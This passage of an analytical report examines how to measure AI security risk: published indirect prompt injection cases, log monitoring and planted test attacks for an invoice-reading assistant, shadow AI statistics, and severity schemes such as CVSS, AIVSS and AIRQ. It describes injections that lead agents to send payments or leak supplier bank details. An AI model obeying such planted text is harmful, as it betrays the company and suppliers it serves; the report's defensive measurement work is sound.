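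Security companies have published individual cases. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 in *Fooling AI Agents*, as well as a scam ad with 24 injection attempts aimed at AI systems that approve ads. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against a working ad checker. Across its telemetry, 28.6% of injections tried to produce irrelevant output and 14.2% tried to destroy data. These percentages describe the mix of attacks, but estimating how common attacks are would also require the number of pages examined.

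Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten cases found by Forcepoint. One contains complete instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. The site that hosts it is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two lists together would count it twice.

The sources disagree about how serious this activity is. Unit 42 and Sewani describe attackers as actively weaponizing injections, while Google sees little sign of that at scale. Neither side is neutral, because Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell protection and Google sells AI systems that attackers might target. Some of the published cases look more like jokes than crimes. One of Sewani's asks the AI to keep inserting the word "cows", and another carries the label "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as a disguise. Other attempts are serious. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content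 Targets AI Agents* reports that the security company Zscaler documented two real campaigns, one of which used fake software documentation to run a payment scam.

None of these counts is an attack rate for a company. Multiplying the accounts-payable team's 200,000 documents by eight per million would give a meaningless estimate of 1.6 malicious documents a year. A web page counts once in such a study however many agents read it, and one operator can put the same line on every page of a site. One family of injections in Khodayari and colleagues' data appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. A fraudster who wants supplier bank details, by contrast, chooses a company and sends it an invoice, possibly many times. The true figure for the department could be zero or several hundred. The web studies are still useful as a warning that interest is growing and as a source of real attack texts for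 the team's next test.

### What the logs can measure

Logs measure exposure well. The team can count how many outside documents the assistant read, and how many of those it read while it could also look up supplier records and send email. Suppose the second count is only 30,000 out of 200,000. An injection in one of the other 170,000 documents couldn't directly cause the leak the team is worried about, unless the assistant carries text from one conversation into the next. If the team removes the email tool from more conversations, it can use the logs to measure exactly how far exposure has fallen, without a detector.

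Production logs can also show sudden changes, provided the team keeps the same detector and threshold. If false alarms were independent and averaged eight per working day, a day with 20 or more would occur by chance only about once in 16 years. In practice they are not independent, because one supplier's new template can trigger dozens, but a reviewer can recognise that in minutes. A fraudster who sends 30 malicious invoices in a day would probably stand out, but one who sends 20 over a year would not.

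Unusual tool use gives a more direct signal, because it shows what the assistant did and doesn't depend on how the attacker worded the document. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that past behaviour is informative. A system that combined limits learned from earlier harmless runs with rules drawn from the user's request reduced the average attack success rate on one benchmark from 38.7% to 16.5%. The accounts-payable team can use a simpler rule for its main concern. A program checks every attempted email and raises an alarm if it contains an account number belonging to anyone other than the recipient. This rule should raise few false alarms, though it could miss a number the assistant has spelled out in words, just as the program in the team's test could.

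A year of silence from that alarm is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. If 20 attacks a year each have a 1.0% chance of success, the team should expect an average of one success every five years, so most years would pass without one. By the rule of three, a year without any detected leak is compatible with a true average of up to three leaks a year, assuming the alarm catches them all. At a 1.0% success rate, three leaks would take about 300 attacks, so a silent year rules out only attack rates above that level.

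The best way to check the monitoring is to plant test attacks in the live system. Over a year, the team slips 200 malicious documents into the normal flow without telling the reviewers. Each document asks the model to send an invented supplier's account number to an address the company controls, so a successful attack does no harm. The team keeps a private list of the planted documents and removes them from its statistics. It also varies the texts and includes some from its latest adaptive attacks, because reviewers and detectors would soon learn to recognise a fixed set.

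Suppose the detector flags 180 of the 200 attacks and the reviewers recognise 150 of those as attacks. The whole process then caught 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 80%. From the records, the team can see whether the detector or a reviewer missed each of the other 50. They can also see how long each catch took, which matters if an attack can trigger an email within seconds.

Planted tests give a detection rate, which ordinary logs lack, but only for attacks like the planted ones. Faulkner and colleagues note this limit for test inputs in general. If reviewers confirm 15 real attacks in the same year, dividing by the 75% detection rate gives an estimate of 20. If real fraudsters are better than the team's testers and only 40% of their attacks are caught, the estimate rises to about 38. The team should include both numbers in its estimate of yearly risk, along with the assumption behind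 each.

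## Estimating the chance of a leak through unapproved AI tools

The assistant's logs don't cover a clerk pasting a supplier list into a chatbot on a personal account. Suppose the accounts-payable department is part of a 2,000-person company whose directors want to know how likely such a leak is in the coming year. The security team can estimate fairly well how many employees use unapproved tools, and can partly measure how often they send sensitive data. But the answer depends mostly on how often that data goes on to cause harm, and the team has almost no evidence on this.

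### What each record shows

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network and proxy logs | Which AI sites company devices contact, and how much they send | The account and the text, unless the company decrypts the traffic; phones on mobile data |
| Browser extension | The account, pasted text and uploaded files | Desktop apps, and browsers without the extension |
| Endpoint agent (security software on a laptop) | Desktop apps, models running on the laptop, data moving between programs | Private devices |
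| Sign-in records | Who reaches an AI tool through the company's login system | Personal accounts |
| DLP software | Text and files that match its rules for sensitive data | Paraphrases, fragments and many screenshots |
| Expense records | Subscriptions that employees claim back | Free accounts |
| Anonymous survey | Use on any device, and the reasons for it | Exactly what people sent, and anyone who won't admit it |

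Personal accounts are hard to spot because employees reach them through the same website as company accounts. A network log may show a visit to ChatGPT but not which account the employee used. A browser extension can identify the account, which is how Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) separates personal from company use.

An employee who logs in to an AI tool with a company email address may still be using a personal licence. In LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026), 47.11% of AI conversations used personal accounts, and 14.39% of the rest combined a company login with a personal licence, so about 55% took place outside a company licence. Sign-in records would miss most of these conversations. LayerX's *Enterprise AI and SaaS Data Security Report 2025* (2025) found that employees almost never reached ChatGPT through single sign-on, which routes logins through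 the company's own system, even when they used company accounts.

DLP software can miss confidential information in pasted text because it typically looks for exact matches, set patterns such as card numbers, and listed keywords. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) explains that employees now share information in prompts, snippets and screenshots that may each look harmless. A clerk who asks a chatbot how to refuse early payment to a struggling supplier reveals confidential information without typing an account number.

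A search of the network logs also finds only the AI sites on its list. Netskope, which sells network and cloud security, tracked 317 AI applications at the start of its latest yearly study and more than 1,600 at the end. A search for "chatgpt.com" would miss software that calls OpenAI's models directly, because that software connects to a separate API address. In the study, 70% of organisations connected to that address.

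Of these sources, only the survey covers private devices, so the others can make a ban look more successful than it is. According to UpGuard, a cyber risk monitoring company, 41% of employees find a way around blocked applications. If the company blocks a chatbot and its clerks switch to their phones, recorded use will fall, but the security team will no longer be able to see what they send.

### What the telemetry studies counted

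Netskope's study uses anonymised records from its customers between October 2024 and October 2025. Among people who used AI applications, the share using personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using company accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The final figures add up to more than 100% because 9% of people used both.

The share of AI users on personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, but the number of people using such accounts rose by about four-fifths because more workers were using AI. Electronics Era, citing Netskope's announcement, reports that the proportion of workers using AI tools each month tripled to 15% over the same period. Roughly 4% of all workers therefore used personal accounts at the start (78% of 5%) and 7% at the end (47% of 15%). These figures are rough because Netskope averages across organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Personal LLM Accounts Drive Shadow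 AI Data Leak Risks* described the 78% and 47% as shares of employees rather than of AI users, which would have meant far fewer people on personal accounts.

Netskope also counted violations of its customers' data policies. The average organisation detected 223 a month, and the top quarter averaged 2,100. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data policy for AI applications, so violations there could go unrecorded. Violations doubled during the year while prompts grew sixfold, so the rate per prompt fell by about two-thirds. Netskope takes this as a sign that detection has not kept up with use. It could also mean that newer users ask less sensitive questions, and the published data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

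LayerX, which sells browser security, reports the same 47% as Netskope's main figure, but the match is probably a coincidence because Netskope counts people and LayerX counts conversations. An employee who had 50 conversations on a personal account and one on a company account would appear once in each of Netskope's groups, but would add 51 conversations to LayerX's total, 50 of them personal.

The two companies' figures for sensitive data are similar when both are expressed per prompt. Netskope's 223 monthly violations are 1.2% of the 18,000 prompts in the average organisation. LayerX found sensitive data in 6.48% of conversations. Its conversations averaged about five prompts, so if each sensitive conversation contained one sensitive prompt, the rate would be 1.3% of prompts. Some of that agreement must be luck, because LayerX mostly found personal details such as names and email addresses,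 while Netskope's largest category was source code.

Cyberhaven, another data security company, reports a much higher rate. In its records from 222 companies, 39.7% of interactions with AI tools involved sensitive data. These interactions include copying and pasting as well as prompts. Cyberhaven counts data as sensitive if the customer's own rules label it that way, and it leaves out customers who label everything as sensitive. Customers with broader rules can therefore appear to leak more, even if they are more careful.

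Personal accounts also made up 32.3% of ChatGPT use in Cyberhaven's data but 61.86% of ChatGPT conversations in LayerX's. Different mixes of customers could easily produce that gap. All three vendors study companies that have bought software to monitor employees or data, and employees at companies without such software may use personal accounts more than any of the vendors report.

### Why the surveys give other answers

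UpGuard's survey found that more than 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and half did so regularly, according to CIO Dive. Particle News' *Shadow AI becomes second largest shadow IT risk at work* reports that 27% used them in a 2025 1Password survey of 5,200 knowledge workers. Judging by Netskope's data, about 7% of workers use personal AI accounts in a given month.

All three figures could be roughly right. A survey can include anyone who has ever tried an unapproved tool, on any device, while telemetry covers a fixed period on monitored devices. Using an unapproved tool is also different from using a personal account. An employee who signs up for an unapproved transcription service with a company email address would appear in a survey about unapproved tools, while one who reaches an approved chatbot through a personal account would appear in a count of personal accounts.

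Press reports of a survey of UK organisations by SailPoint, which sells a product for monitoring shadow AI, add further confusion. ITPro's *UK firms left in the dark over what workers are sharing* gave two percentages from the survey, neither of which measures shadow AI. It said that 67% of organisations couldn't account for what staff shared with AI platforms, approved or not, but Horton (2026), in *Two-thirds of UK firms lack visibility over what staff share with AI*, makes clear that this figure concerned the organisations' own approved systems. ITPro also reported that 35% shared data through external tools. Digitalisation World's *The risks of unsupervised AI adoption in UK enterprises* describes these as third-party collaboration tools, which need not involve AI.

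BlackFog, which sells software to prevent data theft, surveyed 400 IT security decision-makers at British and American companies with more than 500 employees. Mitchell (2026) reports in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* that 47% had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools. Of the affected organisations, 77% said an approved tool was involved, which is about 36% of everyone surveyed.

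The 77% is a share of organisations, so it doesn't mean that approved tools caused 77% of leaks. A company with one incident in an approved assistant and 20 in personal chatbots would count towards the 77%. Companies also monitor approved tools more closely, so they are more likely to notice incidents there. Even so, the result is a good reason to include approved tools in the estimate, since a clerk can paste the wrong supplier's details into either kind of tool.

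It is less clear how the respondents knew what had leaked. Only 48% could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, although 62% could identify which users or departments were sending data. According to another BlackFog figure, cited by TechRadar, 99% of organisations cannot measure shadow AI at all. That is hard to reconcile with the 62%, unless "measuring" meant very different things in the two surveys.

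ShareGate, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders and found that AI had exposed data at 29% of organisations. *ShareGate survey says AI exposed data at 29% of firms* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the survey focused on problems after companies adopted Microsoft's AI tools. BlackFog asked about AI tools generally, and in different countries, so the gap between 29% and 47% is little evidence of which survey is more accurate.

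These companies, like the sponsors of the earlier surveys, gain from alarming results. The drop in personal accounts that Netskope reports is slightly more credible because it makes the problem look smaller. To estimate the company's chance of a leak, the security team still needs to count the company's own users.

### Estimating the users that nobody saw

Suppose the company's proxy logs for October show 300 employees using unapproved AI tools, and its browser extension shows 200. The security team finds 120 names on both lists, so it has identified 380 employees in total.

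The security team can use the overlap to estimate how many it missed, as the accounts-payable team did for attacks that its detectors missed. The proxy logs contained 60% of the people in the extension's records, so if they also contain 60% of all users:

total users ≈ (users in source A × users in source B) ÷ users in both = 300 × 200 ÷ 120 = 500

About 120 people therefore used unapproved tools without appearing in either source. Biologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The 95% interval for the total number of users is about 455 to 540, accounting only for chance.

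The two sources have to cover the same period, and the team has to match people correctly. If the team missed 20 of the 120 matches because names appeared differently in the two sources, the overlap would fall to 100 and the estimate would rise to 600.

Users whom neither source can detect are a more serious problem. The proxy and the extension both run on company laptops. If another 400 employees use AI only on their own phones, the true total is 900, but the formula still gives 500 because neither list includes them. The interval doesn't widen either, because it allows only for chance variation among people who could have appeared on the lists.

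The estimate can be just as wrong when everyone uses a company laptop. For example, a company might have 200 heavy users and 700 occasional ones. If the proxy logs include 80% of the heavy users and 20% of the occasional ones, and the extension's data includes 65% and 10%, the two sources would contain 300 and 200 people, with about 118 in both. The formula would again give roughly 500 users instead of 900, because heavy users make up most of the overlap and make both sources look more complete than they are. Real use is very uneven. In LayerX's data, half of AI users had 12 conversations or fewer, while the top 5% had at least 144.

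The estimate will instead be too high if the proxy covers mainly office staff and the extension is mostly on remote workers' laptops, because few people will appear in both.

The best remedy is an anonymous survey, because it misses different people than the logs do. The security team can't match the answers to names, but it can ask a random sample of employees whether they used an unapproved tool in October and on which devices. Suppose 400 people answer and 180 say yes, including 80 who used only private devices. Scaled up to 2,000 employees, that gives about 900 users, of whom 400 would never appear in the company's logs. The other 500 match the two-source estimate. The result still depends on honest answers, and the heaviest users may be the least willing to respond.

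### From use to harm

The directors can't judge how likely a damaging leak is just from knowing that 900 people use unapproved tools. Most of that use may be harmless, such as a clerk asking how to write a spreadsheet formula. The clerk violates policy by trying to send data that the company's rules forbid sharing. The violation becomes an exposure if the data reaches a service or person not authorised to have it. Harm comes later, if at all, when someone misuses the data or the company has to pay for the consequences.

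Published reports often use a figure for one stage as if it measured another. Electronics Era describes Netskope's 223 monthly violations as attempts to include sensitive data in prompts or uploads, and security software may have blocked some of them before any data leaked. An exposure may also cause no known damage. Akamai describes a US government official who put internal documents from the country's cybersecurity agency into ChatGPT during routine work. The documents were unclassified but not meant for a public AI service.

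Suppose the company has 223 violations a month, or 2,676 a year. If each has the same independent chance h of causing harm, then:

chance of at least one harmful leak in a year = 1 − (1 − h)^2,676

| Chance of harm per violation | Yearly chance, 2,676 violations | Yearly chance, 25,200 violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.6% | 22% |
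| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The last column uses the average for Netskope's top quarter of organisations, 2,100 violations a month. The estimate changes a good deal between an average company and one of these, but it depends far more on the choice of h. With 2,676 violations, changing h can move the chance of a leak from nearly certain to remote.

No log records h, because it depends on events outside the company, perhaps months later. It depends on whether the AI provider keeps the text, whether anyone breaks into the employee's account or the provider's systems, and whether that person recognises what they have found. If a fraudster uses a leaked supplier list, the company is unlikely to find out where the list came from.

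The company's own history does little to narrow the estimate. Suppose it has had 8,028 violations over three years at the same rate, with no known harm. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on h is about 1 in 2,700, which still allows a yearly chance of harm of up to 63%. This bound also assumes that the company would have recognised any harm and traced it to an AI tool.

The value of h also depends on what counts as harm. Regulated data, such as personal, financial or health records, made up 32% of the violations in Netskope's study, which would be about 860 a year here. A company that exposes personal data may have to investigate and notify people even if nobody misuses it. The Australian agency whose temporary worker uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT still had to work out who was affected. For regulated data, 1 in 1,000 could be too low if harm includes that expense, but the chance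 that a criminal uses the data is presumably much smaller. The security team should estimate h separately for each kind of harm and state that both values are judgements.

The formula also treats every violation as an independent risk. In the average organisation in Netskope's data, only 3% of AI users committed violations. A clerk who pastes the same supplier list into the same account every week creates 52 violations a year, but far fewer than 52 independent chances of harm. Such repetition makes the estimate too high, while undetected violations make it too low, and the company doesn't know how many of those there are.

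The violation count is still useful for judging controls. If h stays the same, halving the number of violations halves the expected number of harmful leaks, whatever h is. The team can therefore say with some confidence that improving the approved chatbot reduced the risk, provided its survey shows that employees haven't switched to using unapproved tools on their phones.

### Breach reports and the $670,000

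Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examines 31,000 security incidents, including 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Verdict. It ranks shadow AI as the third most common non-malicious insider action, with a share four times that of the previous year. Cybersensus' *The Report That Keeps Moving the Same Direction* explains that this ranking comes from data loss prevention (DLP) data. The ranking therefore covers detected behaviour and doesn't measure how likely that behaviour is to lead to harm.

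The report's best-known AI figure is that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, up from 15%. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes the report as counting all such use, "authorized or not". But the summary at the top of Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly describes the 45% as employees using unapproved tools, and Verdict repeated the mistake. A company that made the same mistake would count employees who use approved assistants as shadow AI users.

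Verizon also reports that 67% of AI users have non-corporate accounts. LayerX's 2025 report has the same 45% figure and says that 67% of AI use is through personal accounts. The matches may be chance, but Verizon's report used browser data from at least one vendor, Keep Aware. It is unclear whether Verizon and LayerX share data, so their figures can't be counted as independent confirmation of each other. Akamai's report is clearly not independent of LayerX's, because Akamai bought LayerX and reuses its numbers.

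Articles about shadow AI often say that it adds $670,000 to the cost of a data breach. TechRadar credits the number to research by the security company Netwrix, but it appears in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, for which the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed people at 600 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2024 and February 2025. Breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI, $670,000 more than the $4.07 million average at those with little or none.

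The $670,000 figure comes from comparing two groups of companies that had all suffered a breach. The breach could have been a phishing attack unrelated to AI. IBM makes this easy to miss by giving the figure straight after the share of organisations with breaches due to shadow AI. For breaches that involved shadow AI, IBM gives an average cost of $4.63 million, about $200,000 above the overall average of $4.44 million. That comparison is closer to what the directors want to know, but it still excludes leaks that never became a breach.

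The study also doesn't establish that shadow AI caused the extra $670,000, because some of it may be the cost of understaffed security teams. Breaches cost $1.57 million more at organisations with a severe shortage of security skills than at those with little or no shortage, and understaffed teams probably also tolerate more shadow AI. IBM warns that it left out variables that might explain its results, and that margins of error don't apply because the sample wasn't scientific.

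The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million, in an announcement that doesn't mention shadow AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that shadow AI's share of security incidents more than doubled to 43%. Some of that increase may come from companies looking harder, since 11% of organisations in the 2025 edition didn't know whether they had had a shadow AI incident. Cybersecurity Dive also reports that the average cost of breaches involving shadow AI rose, but gives no amount, so the $670,000 from the 2025 edition can't be presented as current.

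The 43% can't replace the missing value of h either. IBM's sample contains only organisations that had a breach, so it leaves out companies whose employees pasted data into chatbots without having a breach. The security team would do better to estimate the cost of a leaked supplier list by pricing the work it would cause, such as investigating the upload, contacting suppliers and checking recent changes to bank details, and adding any payments a fraudster might divert.

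## Scoring schemes that rank systems by severity

A company with 40 AI agents probably can't run a 1,200-attempt test on each of them, and many of the agents will have no useful logs. Security teams in this position often use a scoring scheme, in which someone rates a flaw or a system against a checklist and a formula turns the ratings into a number, usually out of ten.

| Scheme | What it scores | Main inputs | What a high score means |
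|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | One flaw in a piece of software | How hard the attack is and what it damages | A severe flaw |
| AIVSS | One flaw in an AI agent | The CVSS score, ten traits of the agent, and its defences | A severe flaw, given what the agent can do |
| AIRQ | A whole agent | Attack surface, possible damage and defences | An agent whose defences justify its powers |

### CVSS

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual way to rate flaws in ordinary software. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. In the current version, 4.0, the rater answers 11 questions. Five are about the attack, including whether it works over the internet, what access the attacker needs and whether a user has to do something. The other six are about damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of any systems connected to it.

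Version 4.0 gets its scores from a table based on experts' rankings of different combinations of answers. The previous version, 3.1, used a formula for the part of the score that covers the attack:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each of the rater's answers has a fixed number. For a malicious invoice that arrives by email and takes effect when a clerk asks for a summary, the result is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or about 2.8 out of a possible 3.9. If the rater decides the attack is complex, 0.77 becomes 0.44 and the result drops to 1.6. A committee chose these numbers, and they are not measured success rates.

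A CVSS base score measures how severe a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it. A separate system called EPSS estimates that likelihood.

### The 2024 study of 56 attacks

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (December 2024), Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested whether CVSS and three other schemes could tell attacks on language models apart. They collected eight attacks of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and data poisoning. GPT-4o and two other AI systems rated every attack, and the researchers averaged the ratings and checked the reasoning behind them.

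The scores barely varied. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the schemes' questions, especially those with a fixed set of answers, don't suit these attacks. They called for new schemes designed for language models.

The method may explain some of the similarity between the scores. Averaging three ratings and rounding the result removes some of the differences between attacks. The study also rated techniques from research papers, and a technique has no definite impact until someone specifies the system it targets. In two OWASP examples of prompt injection, the CVSS score is 9.4 for an attack on an agent that can run code on internal systems and 2.1 for one that makes an assistant give inaccurate answers.

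The AI raters were also less reliable than the study suggests. As a check, the researchers had them rate nine known software flaws that already had official ratings. The AI raters matched every CVSS answer for seven flaws, but under SSVC, which uses a decision tree to set priorities, they matched all four answers for only one. The CVSS result may also overstate their accuracy, because the flaws dated from 2014 to 2019 and the models could have seen the official ratings in training.

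### AIVSS

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from CVSS and adds points for what the agent can do. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current version to 19 March 2026. OWASP published that version jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the firm behind the AIUC-1 standard.

The rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits, including autonomy, access to tools, memory, unpredictability and the ability to modify itself. Then:

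uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

In OWASP's example of the assistant that gives inaccurate answers, the ten ratings add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, which raises the score from 2.1 (Low) to 7.1 (High). OWASP takes an uplift this large to mean that the company should restrict the agent rather than focus on the flaw. This is sensible advice for prompt injection, which nobody knows how to eliminate.

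However, the High rating depends on the self-modification score, which OWASP sets at the full 1.0 because the attacker gradually changes the assistant's goal. Under OWASP's rubric, 1.0 is for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code, while 0.5 is for those that can change only their own prompts or settings. A rater who chose 0.5 would get an overall score of 6.7, which is Medium.

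AIVSS also separates flaws less well than CVSS does, at least in OWASP's ten worked examples. The CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, while the AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. Only one pair of examples swaps places, ending up 0.1 apart, although OWASP says the uplift can significantly change the order of findings. The examples all assume a working attack and weak defences, so scores in a real list would probably vary more.

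Much of that variety would come from the mitigation factor. Strong defences cap the score at 6.7, so no flaw can rank above Medium. With partial defences, none can be Critical. For a flaw that starts at 9.4, the ten ratings together can add at most 0.6 points, while strong defences remove about three. OWASP reserves the "strong" label for defences validated under real conditions, so a company has to test its agent before it can claim the largest reduction.

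### Scoring a whole attack path

An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into the steps that lead to it. For the accounts-payable assistant, the goal might be to obtain another supplier's bank details. The attacker first has to get instructions into the model's input, through an invoice *or* an email. The model then has to follow them, look up the record *and* send the details out. A control on outgoing email would block both routes, which is hard to see from a list that scores each flaw separately.

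In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (March 2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi applied this approach to a hypothetical healthcare assistant that reads patient records and calls outside services. They built trees for three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records and disrupting access. They gave each step a CVSS 3.1 exploitability rating, taken from a comparable known flaw where one existed and otherwise from stated assumptions. They combined the ratings along each path, then changed them to represent defences such as stronger logins or prompt filters, and compared the results with the defences' costs.

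Many threats shared a few main paths and choke points. Nagaraja and Bahsi present the method as an answer to the 2024 study, arguing that CVSS can distinguish between complete paths, even if not between isolated attacks. That seems right, and the trees are useful for deciding where to put a control. The path scores are less convincing. They aren't probabilities, so a defence that halves a path's exploitability score doesn't necessarily halve the number of successful attacks.

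### Scoring the accounts-payable assistant with AIRQ

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) is the easiest of the three schemes to apply to a whole assistant. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* publishes the full rubric. The rater first scores ten attack-surface factors from 0 to 4. A factor can gain up to two more points if there is evidence that an attack works on this agent, but its score is capped at 5. The accounts-payable team counts its own test as a demonstration, which is worth one point, and adds it to the two factors the test covered most directly.

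| Attack surface factor | Weight | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 12% | 1 | Only clerks can give it instructions directly |
| External data | 14% | 3 + 1 | Anyone can send an invoice, and the test found working attacks |
| Memory | 10% | 0 | It keeps nothing between conversations |
| Reasoning | 8% | 2 | Planted text sometimes changes its goal |
| Planning | 8% | 2 | It chooses its own steps |
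| Tools | 15% | 2 | It can look up records and send email, but can't run code |
| Orchestration | 10% | 2 | It can take several steps without approval |
| Other agents | 8% | 0 | It works alone |
| Output | 7% | 3 + 1 | Its emails can carry data out, as the test showed |
| Configuration | 8% | 1 | The company's own developers control the settings |

The weighted average is 1.86 out of 5, or 3.72 out of 10. But AIRQ sets a minimum of 4.8 for any agent with Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. The assistant has all three, so its attack surface score is 4.8. The score would be the same even if every rating in the table were half a point higher.

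The next score, blast radius, measures the damage a hijacked agent could do. Its six factors also run from 0 to 4. The assistant gets 0 each for running code, accessing passwords and keys, and deploying software. It gets 1 for read-only access to files (weight 15%), 1 for network access because the company blocks email to unfamiliar addresses (20%), and 3 for acting without required approval (15%). The weighted average is 0.8 out of 4, so the blast radius is 2.0 out of 10.

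For defences, the team awards up to 3 points in each of five areas. It gives 2 for input filters, 2 for isolation, 1 for limits on actions, 1 for output checks and 2 for monitoring, a total of 8 out of 15. The final formula is:

AIRQ score = B × (A × D ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ (A + 5)

Here A is the attack surface, B is the blast radius and D is the defence total. The assistant scores 2.0 × (4.8 × 8 ÷ 7 + 5) ÷ 9.8, or 2.14.

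AIRQ also places each agent in one of four quadrants, using only the attack surface and defence scores. The assistant is a "Tight Operator", with a limited attack surface and good defences. The AIRQ report describes this quadrant as the lowest-risk profile. Yet Adversa AI's guide to interpreting the scores labels anything below 3 "critical risk".

The contradiction arises because the score is meant to show how much capability a company can reasonably adopt, which Adversa AI calls "AI Risk Appetite". The formula multiplies everything else by the blast radius, so a more dangerous agent gets a better score if its other ratings stay the same. An agent with an attack surface of 8, a blast radius of 8 and only 3 points for defences would score 5.19, which the guide labels "low risk".

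The accounts-payable team could even improve its score by removing a protection, such as the block on unfamiliar addresses. The network rating would rise from 1 to 3, raising the blast radius to 3.0, and the score for output checks would fall from 1 to 0. The combined score would then rise from 2.14 to 3.00, moving the assistant out of the "critical risk" band. A company assessing danger should therefore use the three component scores and ignore the combined one.

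Even the six factors of the blast radius do not cover the sensitivity of business records, which matters most to this department. The assistant would get the same 2.0 if it handled non-sensitive records instead of bank details.

### What AIRQ found in 100 agents

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 3 June 2026) scores 100 agents in ten classes, including coding tools, browser agents and office assistants. It places 40% in the worst quadrant, with a large attack surface and weak defences, and 11% in the quadrant for agents that are both capable and well defended.

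Adversa AI, which sells AI security, leads the project behind the report, with contributors and reviewers from organisations such as OWASP, NIST and Cisco, although Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* calls the report the work of independent researchers. Two of the report's three authors, Neelou and Polyakov, also contributed to AIVSS, so the two schemes aren't fully independent. AI software collected public evidence about each agent, calculated the scores and checked them. People then reviewed anything it flagged and approved the final list. The scores describe each product's documented default settings, and nobody attacked the agents to produce them.

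Of the agents studied, 98% combined private data, untrusted content and outbound actions. The share is high partly because the researchers excluded tools that only chat and required at least two of four abilities: acting autonomously, using tools, remembering things and breaking a task into steps. They also counted capabilities regardless of defences. Neelou and colleagues say that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent in production, but the figure shows only that such an attack has a possible route. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues described, most attacks on each model failed.

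The report also found that 83% of the defence points AIRQ awarded were not publicly verifiable, meaning they had no support from published research, inspectable code or documented certification. Neelou told Help Net Security that independent verification meant evidence from public sources rather than vendors' confidential documents. Some of these defences may work well, so the figure doesn't estimate how many fail, but a buyer can reasonably use it as grounds for asking a vendor for test results.

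Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution alone explains 76% of the variation in blast radius. This is partly a result of how the scheme calculates the score, because the ability to run code makes up 20% of it, and agents that can run code usually also have the file and network access that raise it further. The report's claim that sandboxing cuts "residual risk" by a factor of about 2.6 needs similar caution, because AIRQ's inputs don't include how often attacks succeed.

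### Arithmetic on labels

The ratings in these schemes are ordinal, so they rank severity without measuring how much it differs between ratings. An agent that can write anywhere in a user's home directory gets 3 for file access and one with limited read-only access gets 1, but nobody has shown that the first can do three times as much damage. Multiplying or averaging these ratings treats the gaps between them as if they had been measured.

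OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical. But it considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because the first is Medium and the second is High. A half-point disagreement over one trait can move a score that far, so a small difference across a category boundary is no more reliable than one within a category.

A related problem affects risk matrices, which are grids that combine a likelihood label with an impact label to give a colour or rank. Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) showed that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a company calls anything with a yearly chance below 10% "unlikely", anything above that "possible", and any loss over $100,000 "major". A fraud with a 9% chance of costing $900,000 is rated "unlikely" and "major". A data leak with an 11% chance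 of costing $110,000 is rated "possible" and "major", so it ranks higher. Yet the expected yearly loss is $81,000 for the fraud and $12,100 for the leak.

Cox found that the errors are worst when frequent risks tend to be minor and rare ones severe. A risk matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. AI incidents in a company may well follow that pattern, with many harmless policy violations and an occasional costly fraud.

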